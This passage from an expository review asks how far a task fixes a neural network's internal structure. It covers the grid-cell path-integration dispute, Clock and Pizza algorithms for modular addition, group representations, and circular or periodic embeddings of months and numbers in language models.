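| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal representations from the random ones it started with.

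The top row supports the contravariance principle, at least for dynamics. Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels while keeping the network size fixed, which would raise $m$ but not $d$. They got the same pattern in the pulse task when they lengthened the delay, and when they asked for the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign.

The weights are harder to explain. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the spread in this study's weights to reordering, rescaling, and redundant or unused units. But the distance measure already corrects for reordering, and tanh units, unlike ReLU units, can't generally be rescaled without changing the function. The remaining explanations are redundant or unused units, real differences in the computation, and sign flips, which the measure doesn't correct for. It would count two networks as different even if they differed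 only in flipped signs, and the distance between them would grow with the size of their weights. Harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, so sign flips may account for some of the increase in distance.

The study also doesn't measure quite what the theorems describe, because weak alignment concerns a layer's representations, not how they change over time. When Huang and colleagues compared representations by looking for directions shared by two networks' activity, the four factors didn't constrain the representations in the same way as they constrained the dynamics.

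Huang and colleagues found that wider networks differ less from one another at all three levels, and in one task they confirmed this across widths from 32 to 512 units. This is consistent with the split-unit argument, which shows that more units allow more ways to compute the same function. The experiment compares only trained networks, and extra units can add a vast number of solutions that training almost never finds. The result is also consistent with the bound $m/d$, which falls as a network gets wider but sets only a minimum for the similarity.

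The effect of width also depended on the training recipe. Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant as they widened the networks. Under standard training, widening weakens feature learning and can make the dynamics less alike. So networks that aren't minimal can still end up similar, but partly because of how they were trained. The finding then holds for a narrower reference class, the solvers that a certain recipe produces.

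### The grid-cell dispute

A long-running dispute in neuroscience shows how easily a design choice can be mistaken for a requirement of the task. Grid cells are neurons in mammals that become active whenever the animal is at one of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. They are grouped into modules, and the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. There is good evidence that grid cells serve path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration, but spared other cells that respond to location.

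From 2018 onwards, several groups trained recurrent networks to path integrate and reported units that looked like grid cells. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical explanation. A longer version from 2023, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, lists among its highlights that "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". If the task alone were responsible, it would fix the mechanism down to the behaviour of single units.

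In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested the claim on more than 11,000 networks. Each received a series of velocities and had to report its position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. A network passed if its average error was under 10 centimetres. The standard for having grid cells was lenient, requiring only one unit with a high enough score for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to track position, but few had even one such unit.

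Whether grid cells appeared depended on the format in which the networks had to report their position. Plain coordinates didn't produce them. Neither did targets with a simple bump of activity around each location, modelled on the brain's place cells, which respond to one or a few places. Grid cells appeared when each target had a bump surrounded by a ring of suppression, and then only for a very specific shape of bump and ring. With a slightly different formula for the ring, only one run in 1,086 matched this result, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did not. Targets of this kind favour patterns that repeat at a certain distance, and the width that the researchers chose for the bump set the spacing of the grid. Real place cells show no such ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets varied widths and several bumps each, as real place cells have, the networks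 tracked position just as well but the grid cells disappeared.

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, including Yamins and Nayebi, replied that grid cells had appeared exactly where their theory predicted them. According to a rejoinder by Schaeffer and colleagues, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), the reply had shown robust grid cells for bumps between 11 and 13 centimetres wide, in networks of 4,096 units. The original test had covered widths from 8 to 20 centimetres with 1,024 units. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that test with 4,096 units and found the grid cells just as sensitive to width.

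The Sorscher group had also released code that produced lattices from simple bumps, though the lattices were square. The rejoinder attributed them to an unusually high rate of dropout, the random silencing of units during training. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the networks could still track position.

The theory may well be roughly right about when grid cells appear, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that they often failed to appear even under the conditions it specifies. But the theory is about the targets, so it applies equally to networks that receive no velocities and therefore can't path integrate. The Sorscher group itself obtained grid-like units in such networks. The better the theory explains the grids, the less they can show about what path integration requires. A reviewer's published comment on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* notes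 that critics have objected to using models like these both to support a hypothesis about what grid cells are for and to identify the biological constraints that produce them. If researchers adjust the constraints until grid cells appear, the grid cells are no longer independent evidence for the task.

The dispute also affects the kind of evidence that Cao and Yamins rely on. Earlier work had found that path-integrating networks predicted recordings from one mouse's grid-cell region nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. This puzzled Schaeffer and colleagues, because the networks had few grid cells and only one grid spacing, while the brain has several. They noticed that networks with higher-dimensional activity made better predictions, and suggested that such activity simply gives a regression more independent patterns to combine. If so, a network could predict the recordings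 well without sharing the brain's mechanism. Yamins and Nayebi answer that in vision each brain area best matches a different stage of the network, and the stages follow the same order as the areas, which high dimensionality alone wouldn't explain.

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington see the reliance on place cells of a shape that nobody has observed as a greater problem than the sensitivity to settings, since the brain could simply use the settings that work. In their view, grid cells follow from the combination of path integration, a code that distinguishes many positions when the readout is nonlinear, and low, non-negative firing rates. Without path integration, a code for position tends to produce place cells, or lattices without the shared orientation seen in the brain.

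With one cell per location, 90 cells can represent 90 locations. The same 90 cells, split into three modules of 30 with one active cell in each, have $30^3 = 27{,}000$ combinations. Because the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another, a step north always changes the active cell in the same way, wherever the animal is. Path integration therefore explains why the cells are shifted copies, and the need to represent many positions explains why there are multiple modules. Dorrell and Whittington consider it still unexplained why the brain updates these modules with cells tuned to both a lattice and a heading. *A group theoretic perspective on path integration* (Kunin, Kymn and colleagues, 2026) has since reported networks whose units abruptly specialise in single wave patterns and form separate modules, as a step towards a more general theory.

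## In modular addition, what does the arithmetic fix and what does the network choose?

Modular addition lets us ask the same question about a mechanism that researchers understand almost completely. The task is to add two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, the modulus. On a clock face, where $p = 12$, 10 plus 5 is 3. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as separate tokens that don't indicate the numbers' size or order, and it must score the correct answer $c$ highest among $p$ candidates.

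Nearly all the networks that researchers have analyzed solve modular addition with sines and cosines. The frequencies they use vary with the random seed. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether the intermediate steps also vary.

### Angles in place of numbers

Suppose a network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $2\pi f a/p$. The whole number $f$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start. The sine and cosine of this angle make up a Fourier feature of $a$. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. A full turn brings a point back to where it began, so the circle discards multiples of $p$ by itself. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

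$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f (a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

which, for a prime $p$, reaches 1 only when $c$ is right.

With $p = 7$ there are three different frequencies, because 4, 5 and 6 give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1. The margin in the last column is the right answer's score minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| Frequencies used | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Margin |
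|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

The margin rises partly because there are more cosines. But the margin per cosine also grows, from 0.38 to 0.80 to 1.17, because each frequency has a different runner-up.

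The other two pairs of frequencies also have a margin of 1.60, because doubling every number in a correct sum leaves it correct: $5 + 4 = 2$ becomes $3 + 1 = 4$. Doubling therefore only renames the numbers, and it turns frequency 1 into 2, 2 into 3, and 3 into 1. Since the tokens don't show which number is which, nothing in training favours one pair over another. If a network uses two frequencies, learning which two gives us $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information about that network, while learning that it uses cosines gives us almost none if nearly every solver does.

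### Five frequencies out of 56

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo $p = 113$. With a modulus this large, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

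For each of these, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, where $w = 2\pi f/p$. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them according to the school identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The output weights multiply $\cos w(a+b)$ by $\cos wc$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ by $\sin wc$, then add the results, which gives $\cos w(a+b-c)$. They also add these cosines across the five frequencies, and the peaks coincide only at the right answer.

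The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The weights from the MLP's neurons to the output have only ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with this sum, its loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

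The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it failed on the rest until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then it abruptly generalised, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss in two ways throughout training, once with only the five frequencies left in and once with only those five taken out. Both measures changed steadily well before the jump. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the cosine circuit alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, then removed the memorised part, and the jump came during this removal. Without such a penalty, the networks did not grok. So the training pairs allowed at least two solutions, and weight decay determined which one the network ended up with.

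The renaming argument also works for $p = 113$. Every set of five frequencies has 55 others that training must be equally likely to produce. Learning which five a network uses therefore gives at least $\log_2 56$, or 5.8, bits of information on average. If all 3.8 million possible sets were equally likely, the average would be 21.9 bits. This information is about the chance outcome of one training run, since a renamed network would do the task equally well.

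Cosines have appeared in networks trained under quite different conditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found similar algorithms in networks whose weights could take only two or three values. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) covers sums of more than two numbers, including four numbers modulo 31. In *Assign and Add* (2026), modular addition was only one part of a larger task, but the example neuron matched the expected wave at frequency 11 almost perfectly.

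### Why training finds cosines

Networks can do modular addition without cosines. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed a network that adds every pair correctly even though its neurons mix many frequencies. They also proved that such networks have a smaller margin relative to the size of their weights than the best cosine networks, so training should avoid them.

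Their proof concerns networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$, and squares the total. Squaring supplies the multiplication that the identities need:

$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta)^2 = \cos^2\alpha + \cos^2\beta + \cos(\alpha+\beta) + \cos(\alpha-\beta).$$

The third term is the useful one, and neurons whose waves have different starting points, or phases, can cancel the other terms. Given at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, in every network with the largest possible margin, each active neuron uses a single frequency and at least one neuron uses each frequency.

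The theorem assumes that the training data contain all $p^2$ pairs, that the penalty on weights is vanishingly small, and that training finds the best possible network. It also assumes an unusual penalty, based on the cube of each neuron's total weight. A neuron's output in these networks also grows with the cube of its weights, so dividing the output among several neurons doesn't increase the penalty. The best network then has the largest margin per cosine, which at $p = 7$ means using all three frequencies. With the usual penalty on squared weights, concentrating the output in a few strong neurons would lower the penalty.

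If all the assumptions hold, the network has no choice of frequencies, so finding out which ones it uses gives 0 bits of information. The transformer with five frequencies out of 56 is far from this optimum. The theorem therefore gives a reason training should find cosines, but it doesn't predict how many frequencies a transformer will use.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues for the opposite extreme. A well-known theory of classifiers predicts that the output weights for $K$ classes will form a simplex, an arrangement in $K-1$ dimensions where every class is equally far from every other. The paper compares this with a circle, which needs only two dimensions. In its example, with $K = 97$, the circle's loss is about 0.24 higher, but the quantity that weight decay penalizes is 13.9 instead of 96.5. The circle therefore has a lower sum of loss and weight-decay penalty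 when the strength of weight decay exceeds about 0.003.

These two arrangements are the ends of a single range. A circle uses one frequency, and a code that uses all the frequencies equally is a simplex, which is why all wrong answers get the same score in the last row of the table. Each added frequency increases separation and uses two more dimensions. Trained transformers usually have a handful of frequencies, and neither theory predicts how many they should have. The numerical example is also far from realistic for trained networks. At the scale it assumes, both arrangements have a loss above 3.5, compared with 4.6 for guessing and nearly zero for a trained network.

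Which frequencies the network uses depends on how training begins. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analysed networks with squaring neurons and very small initial weights. These networks learn one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest in the input encoding. When the encoding was built from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order. Ordinary tokens contain every frequency in equal strength, so this rule doesn't favour any of them. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random initial weights determine which frequencies the network learns.

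Almost any random selection of frequencies will work. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if $p$ is an odd prime and the neurons of a ReLU network have any non-zero frequencies, random phases and matching output weights, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as it gets wider.

### The clock and the pizza

In the account by Nanda and colleagues, attention helps to multiply the sines and cosines. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with $p = 59$ in which attention couldn't do this. Every position had the same fixed attention weight, so the attention layer could only add the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The networks still learned the task, and the embeddings still lay on circles.

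The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, at

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This point is at half the angle we want, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Absolute values solve both problems, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every $t$, and ReLU neurons can easily compute them. The score for answer $c$ then becomes approximately

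$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the midpoints belonging to one answer fill a pair of opposite slices. They called the earlier algorithm the Clock. The two scores differ only in the first factor, which is small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle. At $p = 7$ and frequency 1, two numbers three places apart have a factor of 0.22, so their margin drops from 0.38 to 0.08. At frequencies 2 and 3, the same two numbers have factors of 0.90 and 0.62. A Pizza network with all three frequencies therefore still has a margin of 1.52 for any two different numbers, compared with 3.5 for a Clock network.

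The trained networks showed this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. With three circles, the network got 91.4% of pairs right, while an ordinary transformer with three circles got all of them right. The researchers also measured how much the right answer's score depended on $a - b$, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

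They then trained networks on mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once. A small change in the design could apparently change the algorithm, even with the same task and training data.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task counted as circular, and 6–12% of the deeper ones did. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve. These results are the most direct evidence that the task doesn't force networks to use circles. However, the test for circularity required each of the four main directions of variation in the embedding to be almost a pure wave, so a network that used cosines but blended two frequencies in one direction would also have failed. Zhong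 and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us do arithmetic modulo 15 by working modulo 3 and modulo 5. For example, if the answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14.

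With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the response of a neuron that follows it depends only on a number's remainder modulo 6. The set of numbers with a given remainder is called a coset. Because 67 is prime, a modulus of 67 has no such cosets. The neuron instead responds to numbers at similar points in the wave's cycle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify it.

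They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.4 when the modulus is 113, and six are enough for a modulus ten times larger. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically.

Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used almost every frequency, as Morwani and colleagues had predicted. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, but work by Tan and colleagues suggests a possible explanation. When weight decay acts on several layers in a row, it penalises the number of dimensions the layers use together, and each frequency needs two dimensions.

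The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is loose for a prime modulus, which can't be split into smaller factors. The network does score answers at several frequencies and add the scores, but Clock and Pizza already had this in common. The more substantive disagreement is about the neurons, which Nanda and colleagues had described with products of waves. McCracken and colleagues found that a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no product, fitted the inputs to the first layer of neurons very well in both kinds of transformer.

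Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, worked out what such neurons look like as a group. The input to neuron $i$ is

$$\cos(wa + \phi_i) + \cos(wb + \psi_i),$$

where $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are phases. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend on only two numbers, $\cos wa + \cos wb$ and $\sin wa + \sin wb$. The possible inputs then form a flat disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive the four sines and cosines separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring.

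They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. Both had the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They then trained hundreds of new networks and compared which input pairs the neurons responded to most strongly. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were about 0.02 apart, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. A plain MLP that added the embeddings was about 0.1 away from either. Only the MLP that received the two embeddings side by side had the torus.

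Ordinary attention therefore doesn't seem to give the MLP the finished sum of angles that the Clock algorithm requires. But this finding concerns an early stage of the computation. The scores that Zhong and colleagues measured at the output still differed, and two networks can start from the same disc and process it differently.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and treat the torus as part of the same family, because the disc is a flattened version of it. This is correct, but any neuron that adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ reads from some flattened version of the torus, so most of the agreement follows from the form of the neurons. One reason the disc and the torus differ is that a network that receives its embeddings side by side can tell $a + b$ from $b + a$, while one that adds them can't. The task doesn't require the order of the inputs, so whether the network keeps it depends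 on the architecture.

### From addition to shuffling cards

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another, in which the result of two shuffles can depend on their order. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the operations of several groups, including the card shuffles.

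They proposed a generalisation of the Clock algorithm. The network replaces each operation $a$ with a matrix $\rho(a)$, such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation. The score for candidate $c$ is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1},$$

and it is largest when $c$ is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations of a plane, and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$.

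The main card-shuffling network used two of the six non-trivial basic representations. One assigns $+1$ to a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and $-1$ to one that takes an odd number. The trace of the other, the "standard" representation, is the number of cards that the candidate answer $c$ puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. When the two representations are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, with three cards out of place, scores 2. The two representations together explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the scores, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70%.

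Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks with other seeds and architectures also followed this algorithm, but differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The choice may be less arbitrary here than in modular addition. No renaming can turn a representation by single numbers into one by $4 \times 4$ matrices, so training can favour one over the other. In the main network, the sign representation appeared after about 250 passes through the data and the standard representation after about 50,000.

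As McCracken and colleagues recount, Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and described them instead by cosets, such as the set of 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. McCracken and colleagues regard this as a refutation of the earlier account, but the two descriptions overlap more than that suggests. A weighted sum of the entries in a shuffle's standard representation matrix shows, up to a constant, whether the shuffle moves the top card to third place. A network that checked each card's position and counted the matches would therefore give the same scores as one that multiplied the matrices and took the trace. Tests on the embeddings and outputs can't distinguish these networks, so one has to establish whether the hidden neurons multiply matrices or test for coset membership. Wu and colleagues (2024) have since worked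 towards a unified account of such networks.

### How finely to describe the algorithm

Whether modular addition has one solution or many depends on how detailed the description of the solution is. The table lists descriptions from coarse to fine for networks trained with a prime modulus.

| Description of the network | Marr's level | Which solvers share it |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs the remainder of $a + b$ | Computational | All, by definition |
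| It scores answers with cosines and adds the scores | Algorithmic | Nearly all that researchers have analysed in detail |
| Its first layer of neurons receives a disc | Algorithmic | Mostly those whose design adds the embeddings |
| It uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Algorithmic | Few, depending on the seed |
| It spreads the work over about 154 of 256 neurons | Implementational | Those with a similar training recipe |

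Zhong and colleagues counted two algorithms where McCracken and colleagues counted one, because only Zhong's group treated the way a network combines the two angles as part of the algorithm. Marr's levels don't settle which count is right, since both descriptions are about representations and steps and so belong to his algorithmic level. The frequencies are also part of the representation, so even a complete account at that level includes something determined by chance rather than by the arithmetic.

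The last row comes from Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, who trained networks with $p = 31$ and two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They varied the learning rule, which determines how much each neuron's weights change in response to an error. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same cosine algorithm. To measure how many neurons carried it out, they used

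$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. If $n$ neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none, this gives $n$. The first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons under a standard learning rule. When the researchers gave every neuron an error signal of the same size, the number rose to 254, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. In layers of 2,048 neurons the gap was much larger, at 332 against 2,046.

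The number of effective neurons varied little between seeds, unlike the choice of frequencies. A researcher could therefore learn something about the seed from a network's frequencies, and something about the training recipe from its number of effective neurons. Spreading the computation over more neurons also made networks more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. Networks that concentrated it in fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that addition had left almost idle.

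## How much of a network's structure is already in its training data?

In modular addition, nothing in the training data favours one frequency over another. Ordinary text has much more structure. For example, "January" tends to appear near "February" more often than near "July", and a network learns regularities like this when it learns to predict text. Networks with different designs and seeds can develop the same internal structure because they were trained on similar text. A task includes the inputs a network is trained on, so this structure can be task-forced. But it may reflect how people write more than what any computation requires, and the network may not use it.

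### Why the months form a circle

Many language models represent the twelve months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle by counting which words occur near each other. Their proofs concern word embeddings, a simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector based on these counts. If words $i$ and $j$ have probabilities $P_i$ and $P_j$, and occur near each other with probability $P_{ij}$, their association is

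$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

This value is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Earlier work had shown that word embeddings learn the strongest patterns in the table of all these values. These patterns are the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of one value per word that are only scaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and stronger patterns have larger eigenvalues.

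Suppose the association between two months depends only on the interval $d$ between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as October and December. Call it $C(d)$. Now give each month $m$ the value $\cos(2\pi km/12)$, a wave that repeats $k$ times a year. Multiplying by the table gives, for month $j$,

$$\sum_m C(m-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}.$$

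The matrix only scales the wave by $\lambda_k$, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue. The cosine and sine give each month two coordinates, which place it on a circle.

The function $C$ determines which circle dominates. For example, if $C$ falls in equal steps from 6 for a month with itself to 0 for months half a year apart, $\lambda_1$ is 14.9 and the next largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_3$, is 2. The circle that goes round once a year then accounts for 83% of the variation among the months. The slowest wave therefore dominates the text's statistics, and models trained on similar text should all end up with the same circle.

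Real text has this symmetry only approximately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured it in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The average association at each interval explained 87% of the variation in association across pairs of months. The predicted positions on the first two circles matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models as well as in word embeddings. Historical years, which don't wrap around, form an open curve with ripples, as the theory predicts.

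### Deleting the month pairs

If the circle comes from months that appear together, removing those cases should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, as though no passage had ever named two of them. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.)

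Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word $i$ its own time of year, $t_i$. The probability of the word at time $t$ is then

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero. If season is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over the year leaves an association that depends only on $t_i - t_j$. That is the same symmetry as before, but it now covers every seasonal word. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries in the table, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words. In a further test, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

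With one dimension per word, the embeddings could reproduce the whole table, including the gaps. Because they are limited to 1,000 dimensions, they keep only the strongest patterns, which include the seasons.

The theory leaves out context, which a transformer can use to tell the month of May from the verb. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, Karkada and colleagues found that the circle became rounder from layer to layer. The network was therefore doing something with the months that a table of word pairs doesn't describe.

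### Chords and stars

The argument also works for other symmetries. Storan and colleagues prove that if the associations among a family of words stay the same under some group of rearrangements, the words' embeddings are built from that group's representations. Chughtai and colleagues found the same representations in networks trained to combine group operations. Here the symmetry comes from the text, not from training on the group.

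One test used the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. Moving a piece to another key shifts every chord by the same amount, and inversion swaps major and minor chords. If we assume that neither change affects the associations between chords, the table of associations needs only 19 numbers instead of 300, and those 19 still explained 82% of its variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, and the strongest pair follows the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

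For stars and constellations, the symmetry is rotation of the sky, and spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. Storan and colleagues reanalysed activations from seven language models for 188 objects and found these patterns in the predicted order in five of the models. The evidence that the patterns come from text is weaker. They searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which associations between objects followed their true distances in the sky, but about one of the 24 would pass this test by chance. The match with the true sky was 0.55 in the four books and 0.92 in the largest language model. They attribute the gap to the small amount of text. They also acknowledge that most families of words may have no such symmetry.

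### Periodic numbers without readable remainders

Models' embeddings of numbers can share a pattern that comes from the training data without representing the same information in a usable form. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in order and measured how strongly they repeat at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and classical word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

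A peak at period 10 suggests that a network represents last digits. To check this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored it on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For remainders modulo 10, a transformer with about 300 million weights scored 85, meaning the probe was right about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer, but it scored at chance.

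They prove that a probe of this kind needs periodicity but that periodicity isn't enough. Their construction places each number on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where the last term counts the complete tens in $n$. With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, well apart from those ending in 6 or 8, so a linear classifier can separate the digits perfectly. With $B = 50$, the numbers lie in their usual order and the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% right. Yet the strength of the period-10 signal depends only on $A$ and is the same in both cases. In the LSTM, too, differences among numbers with the same last digit drowned out the differences between digits.

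Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of its text to find out why a probe can read remainders from it. The peaks remained after every change, but at least one change lowered the probe's score.

| Change to the training data | Mod-10 score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
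| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 41 |
| Each document's numbers replaced by a run from other documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

Token frequencies alone therefore produce the peaks. The remainders require information about which words and numbers appear together, and no single source supplies all of it. The network's design also matters. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total as in a transformer, raised the LSTM from chance to 39. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW.

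Fu and colleagues also tested eight published models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. All eight had almost perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Only DeepSeek-V3 scored well modulo 7, with 84, while the others stayed near chance. Finding readable remainders modulo 7 therefore identifies which of the eight models one has, which is 3 bits of information. Finding readable last digits gives 0 bits, because all eight models have them.

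### How the format of a sum changes the solution

The way text is cut into tokens can also force a structure on a network. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on ordinary addition, using two seeds for each of the two optimisers. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and each token held three digits. In the other, the two numbers and their sum each fitted into a single token.

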